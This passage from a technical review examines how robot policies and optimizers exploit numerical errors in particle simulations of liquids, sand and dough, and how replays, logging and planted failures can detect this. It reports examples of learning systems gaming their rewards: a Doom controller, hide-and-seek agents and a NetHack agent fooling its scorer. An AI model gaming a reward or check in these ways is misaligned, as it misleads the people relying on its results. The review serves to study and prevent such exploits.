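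A filter also does nothing about errors in ground contact. Some of Wang's robots crawl by gripping and releasing a surface, and the program applies friction at grid nodes, so friction may act on a foot before it touches the ground. An optimizer could favour gaits that use this early friction, though that is only an inference from the contact model.

*MOTO*, the implicit MPM framework from 2026, has 16 points per cell. In single-material designs, each point has its own density, so the optimizer can create a gap a quarter of a cell wide, which is narrow enough for the grid to join the material on either side. In designs with several materials, a small neural network determines the mix of materials at each position. The network separates the design from the grid, but it doesn't rule out fine gaps, and one of its layers helps it represent fine detail. *MOTO* describes no filter or connectivity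 check.

The framework's accuracy test bends a solid beam until its tip has moved by about 80% of the beam's length. Results at two grid sizes closely match the exact solution. This is good evidence for the solver, but the test can't detect this error because a solid beam has no gaps for the grid to bridge. The optimized cantilevers resemble published ones, which makes a large exploit unlikely. Smaller gains are harder to judge. Under the heaviest load, using several materials lowered compliance from 24.9 to 23.8, or about 4%, while Li and colleagues' designs changed by up to 7% when they refined the grid. The solvers differ, so this is only a rough guide, but it is a reason to recompute both *MOTO* designs on a finer grid before comparing them.

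### Optimizers that exploit a learned simulator

Some researchers replace the solver with a neural network that predicts each particle's next movement from the particles around it. They train the network on recorded SPH or MPM simulations, and it can run faster than the solver or supply smoother gradients.

Such a network probably inherits the solver's errors, because reproducing them lowers its training error. If particles clump or leak through thin cups in the training runs, the network learns to predict clumps and leaks. It also adds errors of its own, especially for shapes and motions that the training runs didn't include.

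Replaying a result in the original solver reveals only the errors that the learned simulator added. Suppose SPH with a sound speed of 3 m/s lets a 200 ml cup hold 209 ml, and a network trained on it lets the cup hold 211 ml. A 211 ml pour optimized with the network loses 2 ml when replayed in SPH, but the 209 ml left in the simulated cup is still 9 ml more than a real cup can hold. Researchers who saw only the 2 ml loss might conclude that the pour was nearly free of simulation error.

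The orange-peel study by Ramlal and colleagues had this limitation because it treated MPM as correct. The same reasoning applies even though their network predicted the outcome directly instead of moving particles.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by learning systems, describes a controller that Ha and Schmidhuber trained in 2018 inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. The controller learned to move in a way that stopped the imitation's monsters from firing, even when a fireball had started to form. Such a policy fails in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber partly blamed the controller's access to the network's internal state, which players of the game never see. Policies trained on particle simulations often have a similar advantage. SAPO's policies, for example, have access to particle positions.

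### The standard set by rigid-body cases

*AI Finds A Way* also describes well-known exploits of a conventional physics engine. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders pushed ramps through the boundary wall by hitting a corner at the right angle. The seekers "surfed" on boxes because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground. The researchers saw both behaviours directly and traced them to specific features of the simulator.

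That is weaker evidence than a replay with the fault removed, but it is convincing because no real ramp can pass through a wall. Errors in liquids are rarely so obvious. A viewer would notice a ramp vanishing but not a cup holding 4% too much water. A researcher's impression of a video is therefore much weaker evidence for particle simulations, and measurements matter more. The collection's section on weaknesses in training environments has no case involving a liquid or a soft material.

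### The record for pouring, scooping and shaping

The table lists the cases in which a search used a simulation error or may have done so, with the best-tested ones first.

| Case | What the search used | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Beam design in MPM (Li and colleagues) | Disconnected islands smaller than a grid cell | Same design computed on two grids, but the printed values are probably swapped |
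| Orange-peel simulation (Ramlal and colleagues) | Errors in a network trained on MPM runs | Results replayed in MPM |
| Controller for Doom (Dharna and colleagues) | Errors in a learned copy of the game | Exploit absent from the real game |
| Beam design with finite elements (Koga and colleagues) | Solid squares joined only at corners | Better score with the pattern, no check on a finer mesh |
| Hide-and-seek (Dharna and colleagues) | Contact and movement rules of a rigid-body engine | Researchers observed it and identified the cause |
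| Scooping grains (Wei and colleagues) | A spoon that can pass through the container | Researchers reported it without a test |
| Digging in soil (Yang and colleagues) | Unknown; an irregular path with a very low loss | No replay reported |

No case in the table combines a robot task involving liquid, grains or dough with a controlled test. The scooping case comes closest to documented behaviour, but a missing collision rule caused it, not a numerical error. The table omits Feng and Luan's knife-waving policy because the flaw was in its reward.

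Robot policies may exploit these errors more often than published reports show. Most studies of pouring, cutting and kneading report scores from the simulator used for training, and those scores can't reveal an exploit. Replaying the policy with finer particles could reveal one, but this takes a lot of computation, and the researcher may have to adjust other settings to keep the material the same.

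Researchers also tend to fix such a problem and report results only from the fixed version, as with Wei and colleagues' penalty for passing through the container. Elsewhere in machine learning, Dharna and colleagues say that such accounts mostly circulate as informal anecdotes. Of the 26 accounts in *AI Finds A Way*, 16 were newly documented.

Some exploits may not have appeared yet because the searches were small. In the collection, an agent in the dungeon game NetHack was supposed to find a particular character. It learned to eat a mould that causes hallucinations, and the scoring program counted a hallucinated character as the real one. Earlier agents had trained on the same task without finding the trick, and the researchers suspect that theirs found it because it explored more thoroughly. The digging and scooping studies gave their policies little practice by comparison, so policies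 that behaved well in those studies may still find a leak or a false merge with longer training.

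## Do policies made in these simulators work on real liquids, sand and dough?

Some policies made in simulation work on real materials, at least in slow tasks that leave room for error. In a 2026 experiment, a robot that planned its pours in an MPM simulation came within 4 ml of each target on average. A 2025 robot that learned to pour from simulated video missed by about 40%. Testing on a real robot removes all the simulator's numerical errors at once, but it also adds everything the simulator left out, such as air, camera noise and a gripper that slips. When a policy fails on a robot, a simulation artifact is therefore only one possible cause, and researchers seldom find out which cause was responsible.

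### Planning a pour after one practice pour

*FORM* (Tretiakov, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that measures a material in one interaction and then plans new motions for it in MPM. Most earlier methods find a material's properties by repeatedly simulating what the robot did, comparing the result with what happened and adjusting the properties. This took roughly 10 to 25 minutes in the comparisons with FORM, which works directly from the observed motion and takes 2 to 5 seconds.

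For a simple liquid, the stress that resists flow is 2ηD, where *D* is the rate at which the liquid changes shape and η is its viscosity. If cameras show how the liquid moves, the program can compute *D* and the acceleration, which leaves viscosity and pressure unknown. The program multiplies the balance of forces by a chosen pattern of weights and adds it up over the liquid. If the pattern describes a flow that neither spreads nor converges anywhere, the pressure cancels. Each pattern then gives one equation:

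Aη = b

where *A* comes from the shape changes and *b* from gravity and acceleration. If one pattern gave 2η = 2.8 and another gave 5η = 7.2, the best compromise (by least squares) would be a viscosity of 1.43.

A camera can't see the flow inside a real cup, so for the pouring test Tretiakov and colleagues applied the same idea to a simplified model of liquid running over the cup's lip. A Franka robot arm took a cup filled with glycerol to the 300 ml mark and tipped it to 60 degrees while a camera recorded how fast the receiving cup filled. This gave an estimated viscosity of 3.44 Pa·s. They then simulated the same pour in MPM and set a wall-contact coefficient so that the simulated receiving cup got the right volume.

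With both numbers fixed, the program chose only the final tilt angle for each new pour. The arm always tilted at 10 degrees per second and held the cup for 2 seconds before returning it. The researchers fixed the commands and predicted volumes before the real pours, and the robot made no corrections during them. For six targets from 60 to 160 ml, with five pours each, the average received volume differed from the target by at most 3.8 ml. Individual pours could miss by more, and the researchers read the volumes from cup markings they hadn't calibrated.

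Glycerol is a stricter test of a simulator than water would be in this task. Water drains almost at once, so the volume that leaves a slowly tilted cup depends mostly on the cup's shape and tilt angle. On a 45-degree slope, a layer of glycerol 1 cm deep flows at about 20 cm/s, but a layer 3 mm deep flows at only 2 cm/s. Some of the glycerol is therefore still moving when the cup turns back, so the plan has to account for the flow as well as the geometry.

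### Pinching dough into an X

FORM's second robot test used red Play-Doh, butter slime and plasticine. The arm flattened a 45 mm ball of each material while sensors recorded the ball's outline and the pressing force. The program used these measurements to compute the material's stiffness and yield limit. It then planned four pinches to turn a 60 mm square block into a rounded X, and the arm again carried them out without corrections.

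The researchers scored each result by its overlap with the target outline, which is the area the two shapes share divided by the total area the two cover together. The scores were 75.7% for Play-Doh, 72.4% for slime and 77.8% for plasticine. If the result and the target have equal areas, a score of 75% means about 86% of each shape lies within the other. The researchers moved and rotated each shape to fit the target before scoring, so the score ignores errors in position.

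These numbers are hard to judge because the paper gives no score for an untouched block or for a plan made with the wrong material. An experiment in *FORM*'s simulator suggests that the task tolerates errors in the material's properties. Two simulated doughs had the same stiffness, but one yielded at 1,000 Pa and the other at 10,000 Pa. Swapping their plans raised the average surface error from 0.88 to 1.23 mm for the first and from 1.26 to 1.74 mm for the second. A tenfold error in yield limit therefore added less than half a millimetre of surface error. The fingers move to set positions, which largely determines the shape however strongly the dough resists.

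Other simulated tasks in the same study were much less tolerant of errors. When threading a soft rod through a hole, both robots that planned with a stiffness off by a factor of three hit the wall, while both that planned with the right stiffness got the rod through. The researchers didn't try that task on a real robot.

Human performance is another way to judge how hard a shaping task is. *Manipulating Elasto-Plastic Objects With 3D Occupancy and Learning-Based Predictive Control* (2025) reports results for five plasticine shapes, from an easy X to a harder Y and M. For comparison, two amateurs shaped plasticine using a printed tool that works like the robot's gripper and the same number of pinches as the robot.

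### Robots that watch or listen as they work

In *The Sound of Simulation*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained a pouring policy on simulated video with artificial sound. In the simulator, a script moved a container over a cup and computed the tilt angle needed to pour a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the liquid. A neural network that turns video into sound, adapted using 1,031 clips of real pouring, then added the sound. The policy learned to imitate these simulated pours. The researchers varied the liquid's density, viscosity and colour, among other properties, to prepare the policy for unfamiliar conditions.

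Tests on a Kinova robot arm covered eight combinations of liquid and containers, including coffee from a thermos and orange juice from a bottle, with 12 pours each. The error is the difference between the poured and requested amounts, divided by the requested amount. It averaged 0.40 with sound and 0.52 without, and sound helped more when the containers were opaque.

An error of 0.40 is large. A robot that always poured half would be off by 100% when asked for a quarter, 0% for a half, 33% for three quarters and 50% for everything, for an average error of 0.46. The policy with sound did somewhat better than that, and the one without did worse. The generated sound is useful, but the experiment is weak evidence that the policies can measure out a liquid.

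This error can't come from a search that exploited the simulated liquid, because a formula, not a search, set the tilt, and the policy wasn't rewarded for the amount of simulated water in the cup. Errors in the simulated liquid could still have misled the policy about how a cup looks as it fills. The study doesn't separate that possibility from faults in the sound, the vision or the control of the arm.

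*SCOOP'D* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot to lift floating objects out of water with a ladle. In OmniGibson, a simulator built on NVIDIA's Omniverse platform, a script moved the ladle along an arc under the object and lifted it, and the policy learned from the successful attempts. The researchers didn't adjust the simulated liquid to match real water. On a real arm, the policy picked up exactly the requested object in 82.5% of 240 trials with easier objects, such as ping-pong balls and mushrooms, and in 48% of 100 trials with harder ones, such as cream and bottle caps that can sink.

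Feedback probably explains much of this success with an uncalibrated liquid. The policy tracks the drifting object with a camera and moves the ladle to follow it, so it doesn't have to predict where the water will carry the object. A fixed scooping path, adapted from an earlier system and partly aligned by hand, succeeded in 7 of 20 trials with a small cube and 6 of 20 with a ping-pong ball, compared with 17 and 19 for the policy.

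They also found that some correct scoops failed in simulation because the object fell through the bowl of the ladle, which they blame on inaccurate collision checks. This error lowered scores, so, like the leaking cup, it isn't exploitation. But keeping only successful attempts is a mild form of search, because it discards scoops that an error ruined and would keep any that an error had helped.

### Earlier tests on robots

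*Adaptable Pouring* (López Guevara, Taylor and colleagues, 2017) was among the first papers to calibrate a fast liquid simulator, FleX, against real spills. A robot poured 200 g of water in 32 different ways, varying how fast and how far it tipped the jug, and the researchers weighed what landed outside the cup. They used 28 pours to adjust the number of particles and the cohesion in FleX until the fraction of particles spilled in simulation was close to the fraction of water spilled in reality. They used the other four to check the fit.

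The robot then poured into three new cups, and the program now chose the jug's sideways position instead of its final angle. The researchers compared three strategies. One planned entirely in simulation and needed no practice pours, another improved by weighing real spills, and the third combined the two. Learning from real spills alone worked best for the easiest cup, and the combination worked best for the hardest. For the remaining cup, the differences were too small to distinguish from noise. Planning in simulation alone was never clearly best, so real feedback corrected for some error in the fitted simulator, though the comparison doesn't identify which.

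Xian and colleagues ran four of FluidLab's tasks on a Franka arm in 2023: stirring a pattern into frothed milk, catching ice cream in a moving cone, gathering floating objects by paddling, and mixing. They optimized each motion in MPM with gradients, and the robot repeated it without feedback. Judging by eye, they found the robot completed the tasks "reasonably well". The real milk was stickier than the simulated milk and tended to mix again after the stirring tool passed.

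They attribute the gap to inaccurate simulation and differences in material properties, and suggest better material models, a finer grid and more particles. They left these to future work, so nobody knows how much each would have helped. The material settings were rough, since FluidLab gives water, ordinary milk and coffee identical properties.

RoboNinja, a 2023 system by Zhenjia Xu and colleagues, cuts the soft part of an object such as a mango away from its hard core. The team optimized cutting paths in a differentiable simulator and trained a policy to imitate them. When a force sensor on the real robot detects that the knife has hit the core, the system updates its estimate of the core's shape and cuts around it. The robot cut real objects with different cores and soft materials. Its success probably depended more on finding the core than on simulating the flesh accurately, so it reveals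 little about errors in the simulated flesh.

### How a fitted parameter can hide a numerical error

Engineers usually choose viscosity, stiffness and friction values that make the simulation match camera recordings. These values then compensate for the solver's errors as well as describing the material.

Glycerol's real kinematic viscosity is about 0.0011 m²/s. In an APIC simulation with 4 mm cells and 0.0001-second steps, the solver's own damping acts on a 4 cm swirl like an extra viscosity of about 0.0008 m²/s. An engineer who tunes the simulation to match a video of that swirl will set the viscosity to 0.0003 m²/s, and the match will look excellent. On an 8 cm swirl with the same grid and liquid, the solver adds only about 0.0002 m²/s, so the total is about half the real value and the simulated glycerol moves too freely in a larger container.

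Changing the numerical settings also makes the fit wrong. With time steps half as long, the solver loses the same share of motion twice as often, so the extra viscosity in the 4 cm swirl doubles to 0.0016 m²/s and the total is about 70% too high. For water, the fit fails even without such a change. The solver alone adds hundreds of times water's viscosity, so the simulated liquid is too viscous even with the viscosity set to zero, and the fit has to adjust another parameter, such as wall friction, to make the liquid move faster.

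FORM's pouring test may involve this kind of compensation. Pure glycerol has a viscosity of about 1.4 Pa·s at 20°C and would reach the fitted 3.44 Pa·s only at about 11°C. Any water in it would make it thinner. Tretiakov and colleagues call their value an "effective" viscosity, and their simplified model of the lip may have led them to count other resistance as viscosity. The solver's damping can't be responsible, because they computed the viscosity without running the simulator. But they chose the wall-contact coefficient to make the simulated pour deliver the right volume, so it can offset an excessive viscosity, the solver's damping and faulty contact together. The new pours used the same cup, liquid and tilting speed as the practice pour, and such a compensation is most likely to hold when these stay the same.

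The fitted settings in *Adaptable Pouring* are even further from physical properties, because they include the number of particles. If the particles kept their size, changing their number changed how much water the simulated jug held, although the real one always held 200 g. If they shrank as their number grew, fitting their number meant choosing the simulation's resolution. López Guevara and colleagues say that the simulator's parameters may not match physical quantities, and they aimed only to predict spills. But adding particles later to check a planned pour would also undo the calibration.

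Several sets of parameters often match the same observation. Yang, Ji and Lai (2024), in *Differentiable Physics-based System Identification for Robotic Manipulation of Elastoplastic Materials*, fitted six properties of a dough-like material at once: stiffness, Poisson's ratio, yield limit, density and two friction coefficients. They compared the simulation with the real object's shape only before and after a single robot motion, because the tool blocks the camera during the motion. They describe the six properties as "heavily intertwined".

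The final shape of a piece of dough isn't enough to determine both its stiffness and its yield limit. After a plate squashes dough, the dough springs back by roughly its yield limit divided by its stiffness. A dough that yields at 10,000 Pa and has a stiffness of 100,000 Pa springs back by about 10%, and so does one with both values doubled. If the tool moves slowly along a fixed path, the two doughs end up in almost the same shape, but the second takes twice the force. A robot that uses the wrong values will still make the right shape, unless the press needs more force than the arm can supply. FORM avoids this ambiguity for dough by also measuring the force on the plate.

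The fitted values also depended on how Yang and colleagues measured the mismatch. If a simulator could reproduce the real dough exactly, the true parameters would give zero mismatch under every measure. When it can't, the best fit depends on the measure. For example, a misplaced lump might add little to a nearest-point measure but a lot to a one-to-one measure. Different fitted values under different measures are therefore a hint that the simulator is missing something, though camera noise or an optimizer that stops too early can also cause them.

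Fitting can even compensate for a programming mistake. The 2024 paper swaps the formulas for the two constants that control resistance to changes of shape and volume, probably through a typesetting error. If the code contained the same error, a perfect fit to a dough with a Poisson's ratio of 0.4 would give a ratio of 0.1 and about three times the real stiffness, yet the simulation would still behave exactly like the dough. Fitted parameters can therefore give good predictions while describing the material badly. Yang and colleagues report that parameters fitted to one interaction accurately predicted longer, unseen motions.

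Errors in simulated tearing are harder to compensate for. In *EMPM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) fitted MPM's stiffness and Poisson's ratio to videos of people handling rope, cloth, plasticine, bread dough and pita bread. For the materials that keep a dent, the average distance between simulated and recorded points was less than half that of a competing spring-based model. They count the pita's tearing as a success, writing that their method "accurately captures fracture dynamics". But the material model they describe includes elasticity and plasticity and no rule for breaking, so the simulated pita probably tore through numerical fracture. They also sometimes add particles to the reconstructed object, which would change how far it stretches before tearing.

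*EMPM* tests how well a simulation fits real rope and dough, not how well a policy works on them. People guided the two robot arms by remote control while the program updated the simulated stiffness. The updates lowered the distance error by 5% for the rope and 2% for the dough. The researchers present planning with the simulator as a proof of concept.

Planning makes it riskier to rely on fitted parameters that compensate for other errors in the simulator. A fitted simulator is most reliable for motions like the ones used to fit it. A search compares many motions and keeps the one with the best predicted score, so it tends to favour motions that the remaining errors make look better than they are. The more the search can change the speed, container or path, the further it can get from the motions used for fitting.

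### What a successful run rules out

Success on a real robot is the strongest available evidence that a policy didn't exploit a simulation artifact in that task. If the real score equals the simulated score, there is no drop to attribute to an artifact. FORM's glycerol pours come closest to this standard, because the researchers recorded their predictions beforehand and measured the same quantity in simulation and in reality. An artifact could still have added a few millilitres to the predicted volumes, but an extra 20 ml would have shown up unless another error cancelled it.

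A successful robot test is weaker evidence for a simulator when the task tolerates large errors. The suddenly accelerated mug, filled to 1 cm below the rim, spills in reality but not in a damped simulator. If it were filled to 2 cm below the rim, it wouldn't spill in either. A robot test at the lower level would succeed, but it wouldn't show that the damping is harmless.

Success criteria can also be loose. AutomaChef didn't measure how much of the grain arrived, whereas DDBot measured the holes its robot dug.

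Slow motions avoid many artifacts. An arm that tilts a cup of glycerol at 10 degrees per second causes almost no sloshing, so it doesn't matter how quickly the simulator damps waves. Gentle scooping seldom drives simulated particles through a spoon. A simulator that passes a test with slow motions could still be very inaccurate for a fast pour.

Feedback has a similar effect. SCOOP'D's policy could correct its aim when the water moved the object unexpectedly. Its success shows that the policy can cope with differences between simulated and real water, but gives much less evidence of how large those differences are. FORM and FluidLab repeated planned motions without correction, which exposes more of the simulator's error.

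Researchers are also unlikely to run a bizarre motion on an expensive arm, and DDBot's robot tests don't include the irregular digging path with the suspiciously low loss. If exploits tend to look odd, researchers will discard many of them before testing on hardware, and published success rates will describe only the remaining policies.

The experiments also differ in how much freedom their searches had. The table covers the tests described here in which a program searched for a motion in a particle simulator and a robot then carried it out.

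| Experiment | What the search could choose | How researchers judged the real result |
|---|---|---|
| Pouring glycerol (Tretiakov and colleagues) | Final tilt angle | Millilitres received |
| Shaping dough (Tretiakov and colleagues) | Four pinches | Overlap with the target outline |
| Pouring water (López Guevara and colleagues) | Tilting speed and jug position | Grams spilled |
| Milk, ice cream, gathering, mixing (Xian and colleagues) | The tool's velocity throughout the motion | By eye |

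In the carefully measured tests, the search could vary very little. A program that can choose only a final angle, at a fixed slow speed, can't discover that a fast stab fills a simulated spoon through its floor. FluidLab's search had enough freedom to find an exploit like that, but judging the results by eye would miss an error of a few millilitres.

None of these studies reports replaying its chosen motion in simulation with a finer grid, more particles or a different contact method. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of a real-world shortfall comes from numerical error, wrong material properties or missing physics. If FORM's X-shaped dough had also scored 75% in a finer simulation, the solver probably wouldn't be the cause of the missing overlap, and the four pinches might be what limited the score.

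## How can dependence on a simulation error be found and prevented?

The robot studies did not replay their finished motions in simulation with different numerical settings. This check needs no robot and takes a few hours of computing for one motion. It can reveal a pour that works only because of how one program computes water, though it can't prove that a pour will work with real water.

### Replaying a finished pour

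Suppose a policy has learned to fill the 200 ml cup in an MPM simulator. Its engineers can test one of its pours by making the following changes, undoing each before making the next.

1. Record the jug's position and tilt against time in seconds. If they record the movement per time step instead, the jug will move twice as fast when they halve the step.
2. Replay the recording ten times with nothing changed, and ten more times with the jug a millimetre to one side, to measure the spread of the scores.
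3. Halve the width of the grid cells and the time step, and keep the number of particles per cell the same.
4. Go back to the original grid and put more particles in each cell, for example 27 instead of 8.
5. Swap the contact model, for example from springs to SoftMAC's forecast method.
6. Double the artificial sound speed, then double it again. Separately, swap the velocity transfer, for example from APIC to FLIP.
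7. Replay the recording in a different kind of solver, such as SPH or a fluid program that uses only a grid.

As with the overfilled and leaking cups, a drop in score larger than the spread suggests exploitation, and a rise means that the artifact was lowering the score. If the score stays the same, the pour could still depend on an error that the change didn't remove. The table lists, for each artifact, the result that would suggest exploitation.

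| Artifact | Quantity to log | Test | Result that suggests exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed liquid | Greatest density error | Higher sound speed | The cup overflows |
| Leakage | Particles inside solids, particles lost | Another contact model | The spoon comes up emptier |
| Contact at a distance | Gap between tool and material when they start to interact | Smaller grid cells | The tool loses its grip |
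| Numerical fracture | Number of separate pieces | More particles per cell | The dough stays whole |
| Numerical damping | Energy against work done by the tool | FLIP transfer | More liquid spills |
| Missing resistance | Force on the tool | Two-way contact, replaying motor commands | The tool stalls or slips |

Changing one setting can force a change in another. Doubling the sound speed, for example, requires halving the time step, and shorter steps make APIC damp the water more. The engineers can separate the two effects by first replaying the pour with the shorter step and the original sound speed.

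Testing several values of a setting is more informative than testing two. In the example with a 10 cm column of water, the cup holds 9 ml too much at a sound speed of 3 m/s, 2.6 ml too much at 6 m/s and 0.7 ml too much at 12 m/s. If the amount that the cup can no longer hold as the sound speed rises follows this pattern, compression is almost certainly the cause. A fragile pour would give irregular changes.

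The score also has to be comparable across resolutions, so a measurement in millilitres or grams is safer than a count. When Yang and colleagues raised the number of particles in their simulated playdough from 218 to 876, the number of surface squares that contained a particle rose from 89 to 151. A score that counts covered squares would have gone up by 70% with no real change in the dough.

A score that stays exactly the same after the settings change is also suspicious. *AI CFD Scientist* (Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to run fluid simulations. In one of its studies, two runs with supposedly new settings matched an earlier run exactly, most likely because the settings never reached the solver.

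Replaying a pour in a different kind of solver changes many parts of the simulation at once. A viscosity chosen to make an APIC liquid match a video will be too low for a solver with less damping, so engineers should fit the second solver to the same video before replaying the pour. Even then, a lower score shows only that the two solvers give different results, not which one is more accurate.

In *DAPPT*, Han and Deng (2026) trained a robot arm and hand to use tools in a rigid-body simulator, then ran the policies in Genesis, which simulated sand and dough with MPM. This was not a replay, because the policies could react to what they observed. Policies trained on a single version of the tool's path did roughly half as well in Genesis as policies trained on many versions. In a task where the hand presses a dispenser, Han and Deng attribute the narrowly trained policy's worse performance to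 the different stiffness and friction of the dispenser's head in Genesis, which upset the pressing speed the policy had learned. That is dependence on one simulator's contact behaviour, though not on a particle artifact.

### What to log at every step

A lower score doesn't identify the cause, so the program should also log these quantities during the original run and every replay:

- **Greatest density error.** SPH programs compute density anyway. In MPM, the figure should come from the mass that particles put on the grid, not from their stored volumes, which drift.
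- **Particles inside solids.** The program should use the exact shape of the cup, even if the contact model checks only grid nodes. It should also count particles that jump across the wall in a single step.
- **Particles lost.** The particles in the jug, in the air, in the cup and on the table should add up to the starting number. It helps to mark each particle that passes through the cup's opening, since an unmarked particle in the cup must have come through the wall.
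- **Separated pieces.** The program links particles that share a grid node and counts the connected groups. A new group where no blade has passed suggests numerical fracture, unless the material model has its own rule for breaking.
- **Energy against work done by the tool.** Lifting 200 ml of water by 10 cm takes 0.196 J. If the jug did only 0.15 J of work, the solver supplied the rest, perhaps through rebound. If the water loses energy much faster than its viscosity allows, the solver is damping it. With one-way contact, the program can work out the tool's force from the momentum that contact gives to the material.

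Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, build this kind of check into simulations that AI coding agents write. Their wine-pouring simulation has 93,750 SPH particles per bottle and 12 physical checks, including the load on the vessel, the sloshing frequency and when pouring starts. Their simulation of titration, in which a chemist adds one liquid to another drop by drop, has eight checks, including conservation of volume, a leak-tight valve and agreement between force and energy. They found no reported checks of this kind for the earlier liquid benchmarks they compare with their own, including ManiSkill2.

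A simulation can pass some of these checks and still contain the error that matters. The load on the bottom of a cup is correct even when the water there is 8% too dense. Sloshing frequency can also be nearly correct when the damping is wrong. If a wave in the 8 cm mug loses half its height in one second instead of nine, its frequency changes by less than 0.1%. Measuring the water's volume and the wave's decay would reveal these errors.

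### Planting failures to test the checks

Engineers can test their checks by breaking a good simulation on purpose. Somasekharan and colleagues did this for the part of their system that uses a vision-language model to judge whether rendered images of a finished flow fit the requested experiment. Their simulations use OpenFOAM, which is based on grids rather than particles.

They took four finished simulations that had passed and damaged each in four ways, which gave 16 planted failures. They also kept four undamaged controls. Somasekharan and colleagues report that solver-level checks missed these failures. The image check caught 14:

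| Planted failure | Caught |
|---|---|
| A requested output is missing | 4 of 4 |
| A result has the wrong size | 4 of 4 |
| Output files contain zeros or invalid numbers | 4 of 4 |
| The run stops before the flow settles | 2 of 4 |

The two misses came from shortened runs whose stated end time had been changed to match, so the images looked complete. A pouring failure can be missed in the same way if the episode stops before compressed water springs back over the rim. The table covers only the 16 planted failures. A check that flagged every run would have caught them all, so the result for the undamaged controls matters as much.

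These failures are also cruder than most particle artifacts. To introduce subtler ones in a pouring simulator, engineers could make three copies of a good run, lower the sound speed to 3 m/s in one, thin a wall in another and add damping in the third, and then check which changes they can detect from the logs.

The same system compares each simulation with one on a finer mesh and flags results that differ by more than 5%. But the finer mesh is only about 10% finer near walls and 5% elsewhere, so this check can miss large errors. Suppose a result is 30% too high and the error is proportional to cell size. With cells 10% smaller, the result would be 27% too high, a change of about 2%, and the simulation would pass. With cells half as wide, the result would be 15% too high, a change of more than 11%, and the simulation would be flagged.

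### Why only the finalists get a finer simulation

Halving the cell size in MPM multiplies the computation by about 16, as halving the particle size does in SPH. If one simulated pour takes a minute, a training run of 10,000 pours takes a week. Halving the cell size would increase that to 111 days, and halving it again would increase it to nearly five years. Running pours in parallel shortens all these times, but each halving also multiplies the number of particles by about eight, so fewer pours fit on one processor.

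Replaying one recording with five runs for each change would take about three hours, not counting the different solver. That is practical for a few finished pours, but 100 candidates would take 13 days, longer than the training.

There is also a statistical reason to save the check for the end. Suppose a pour that exploits an error has a 5% chance of passing the replay because the finer simulation shares that error. If the engineers retrain after each failure and get a new exploit each time, the chance that at least one of 50 passes is 92%, assuming the outcomes are independent. The process then selects for pours that pass the check as well as the original simulation. Keeping one solver out of this loop and using it once, on the final policy, helps prevent this.

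A second simulator can easily become part of the search, as Genesis did for Han and Deng. They tried random settings of the tool's path in Genesis and kept the best one for each task, which scored 1.5 to 3.8 times as well as the average setting. The best scoop lifted 13.9 g of sand. Some of the advantage over the average setting could come from errors in the simulated sand, so the Genesis score isn't an independent test of the chosen setting, but their trials on a real robot are.

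### Preventing exploits during training

A program can subtract points whenever the simulation log shows a violation. The penalty must be larger than the reward the violation earns. If each millilitre in the spoon earns a point, a 0.125 ml particle that leaks in through the bottom of the spoon earns 0.125 points, so a penalty of 0.1 points still leaves the robot with a gain of 0.025. But a very large penalty also punishes accidental seepage and may teach the robot to pour too slowly. Penalties also apply only to violations that someone thought to log.

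Researchers often vary friction, density and viscosity during training so that a policy doesn't depend on their exact values. They can also vary numerical settings such as the sound speed, contact stiffness, time step and particle layout. Shifting the grid by a random fraction of a cell before each episode takes almost no extra computation, and a policy can then no longer reliably exploit a leak that needs one particular grid alignment.

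Varying the simulation's settings during training works well only if their range comes close to real behaviour. The simulated cup holds 209 ml at a sound speed of 3 m/s and 200.5 ml at 14 m/s. A policy that can't observe the sound speed and is penalized heavily for overflowing will aim near 200.5 ml, which is nearly the right amount. But if waves lose half their height within two seconds at every setting, the policy never trains on the nine-second decay of waves in a real mug.

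*PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that randomizing a rigid-body simulator's parameters still keeps a policy close to the behaviour of that simulator, with its own contact solver and time-stepping. Lei and colleagues trained humanoid robots in three simulators at once and tested them in a fourth, MuJoCo. There, the policies' success rate at completing motions was 52.8% higher than that of policies trained in Isaac Sim alone. The paper also offers a proof that mixing simulators narrows the sim-to-real gap, but the proof assumes that the real world is closer to some mixture than to any single simulator. Three liquid solvers that all damp too strongly would break that assumption.

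A better contact model removes a leak instead of just discouraging the policy from exploiting it. With two-way forces, the material pushes back on the robot, which makes pressing hard more difficult if the arm's strength is limited and the simulated force is about the right size. Each fix addresses only one family of errors, and a contact model that works for cubes still needs testing with a fast stream and a thin cup.

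Engineers can periodically move the policy to a finer grid and continue training it there. If 5% of the simulated pours run on a grid with cells half as wide, total computation rises by only 75%. The policy may unlearn an exploit that no longer earns reward, but it starts from its old behavior and may not explore far from it. It can also learn to exploit any error that remains on the finer grid.

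Limiting a program's choices can reduce its opportunities to exploit simulation errors. Han and Deng avoid simulating sand or dough while the policy learns. People write a family of plausible tool paths, the policy learns to follow them, and the program simulates the material only when selecting a path. For scooping, it selects the angle, distance, insertion speed and lifting speed. The policy therefore can't learn to exploit errors in the simulated sand, but the selection step still can, since a fast enough insertion could fill a leaky scoop. The method also depends on someone knowing roughly what a good scooping motion looks like.

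### Searching for motions on which simulators disagree

A replay tests the motions that a policy learned. Engineers can also search for motions or objects that produce the largest difference between two simulators.

*Rigid Body Adversarial Attacks* (Ramakrishnan, Levin and Jacobson, 2025) searches for stiff objects whose motion a rigid-body simulator mispredicts. Such a simulator needs only an object's outer shape, mass, centre of mass and moments of inertia, which describe how hard it is to spin. The paper keeps these practically unchanged while an optimizer varies the stiffness, density and hollow spaces inside. The optimizer uses gradients from a deformable simulator to make the object's final position differ as much as possible from that of a uniform reference object. Every material is at least as stiff as hard plastic.

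In the rigid simulator Bullet, the altered objects behave like the originals. In the deformable simulator PolyFEM, an altered ball took a clearly different path after hitting a basketball backboard, a toy rabbit bounced off the rim of a bin instead of falling in, and a stack of blocks fell over. The researchers designed the objects in their own simulator and demonstrated them in PolyFEM, so the effect isn't limited to the simulator used for the design. But they built no physical objects, and they write that nobody knows how often such objects arise by accident. Repeated contacts also amplified small differences. The researchers designed the ball using only its first bounce, and later bounces off the rim made the gap much larger, so a large difference at the end doesn't imply a large error at the start.

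For pouring, the search would vary the jug's motion *a* to maximize

D(a) = (score in the training simulator) − (score in the finer simulator)

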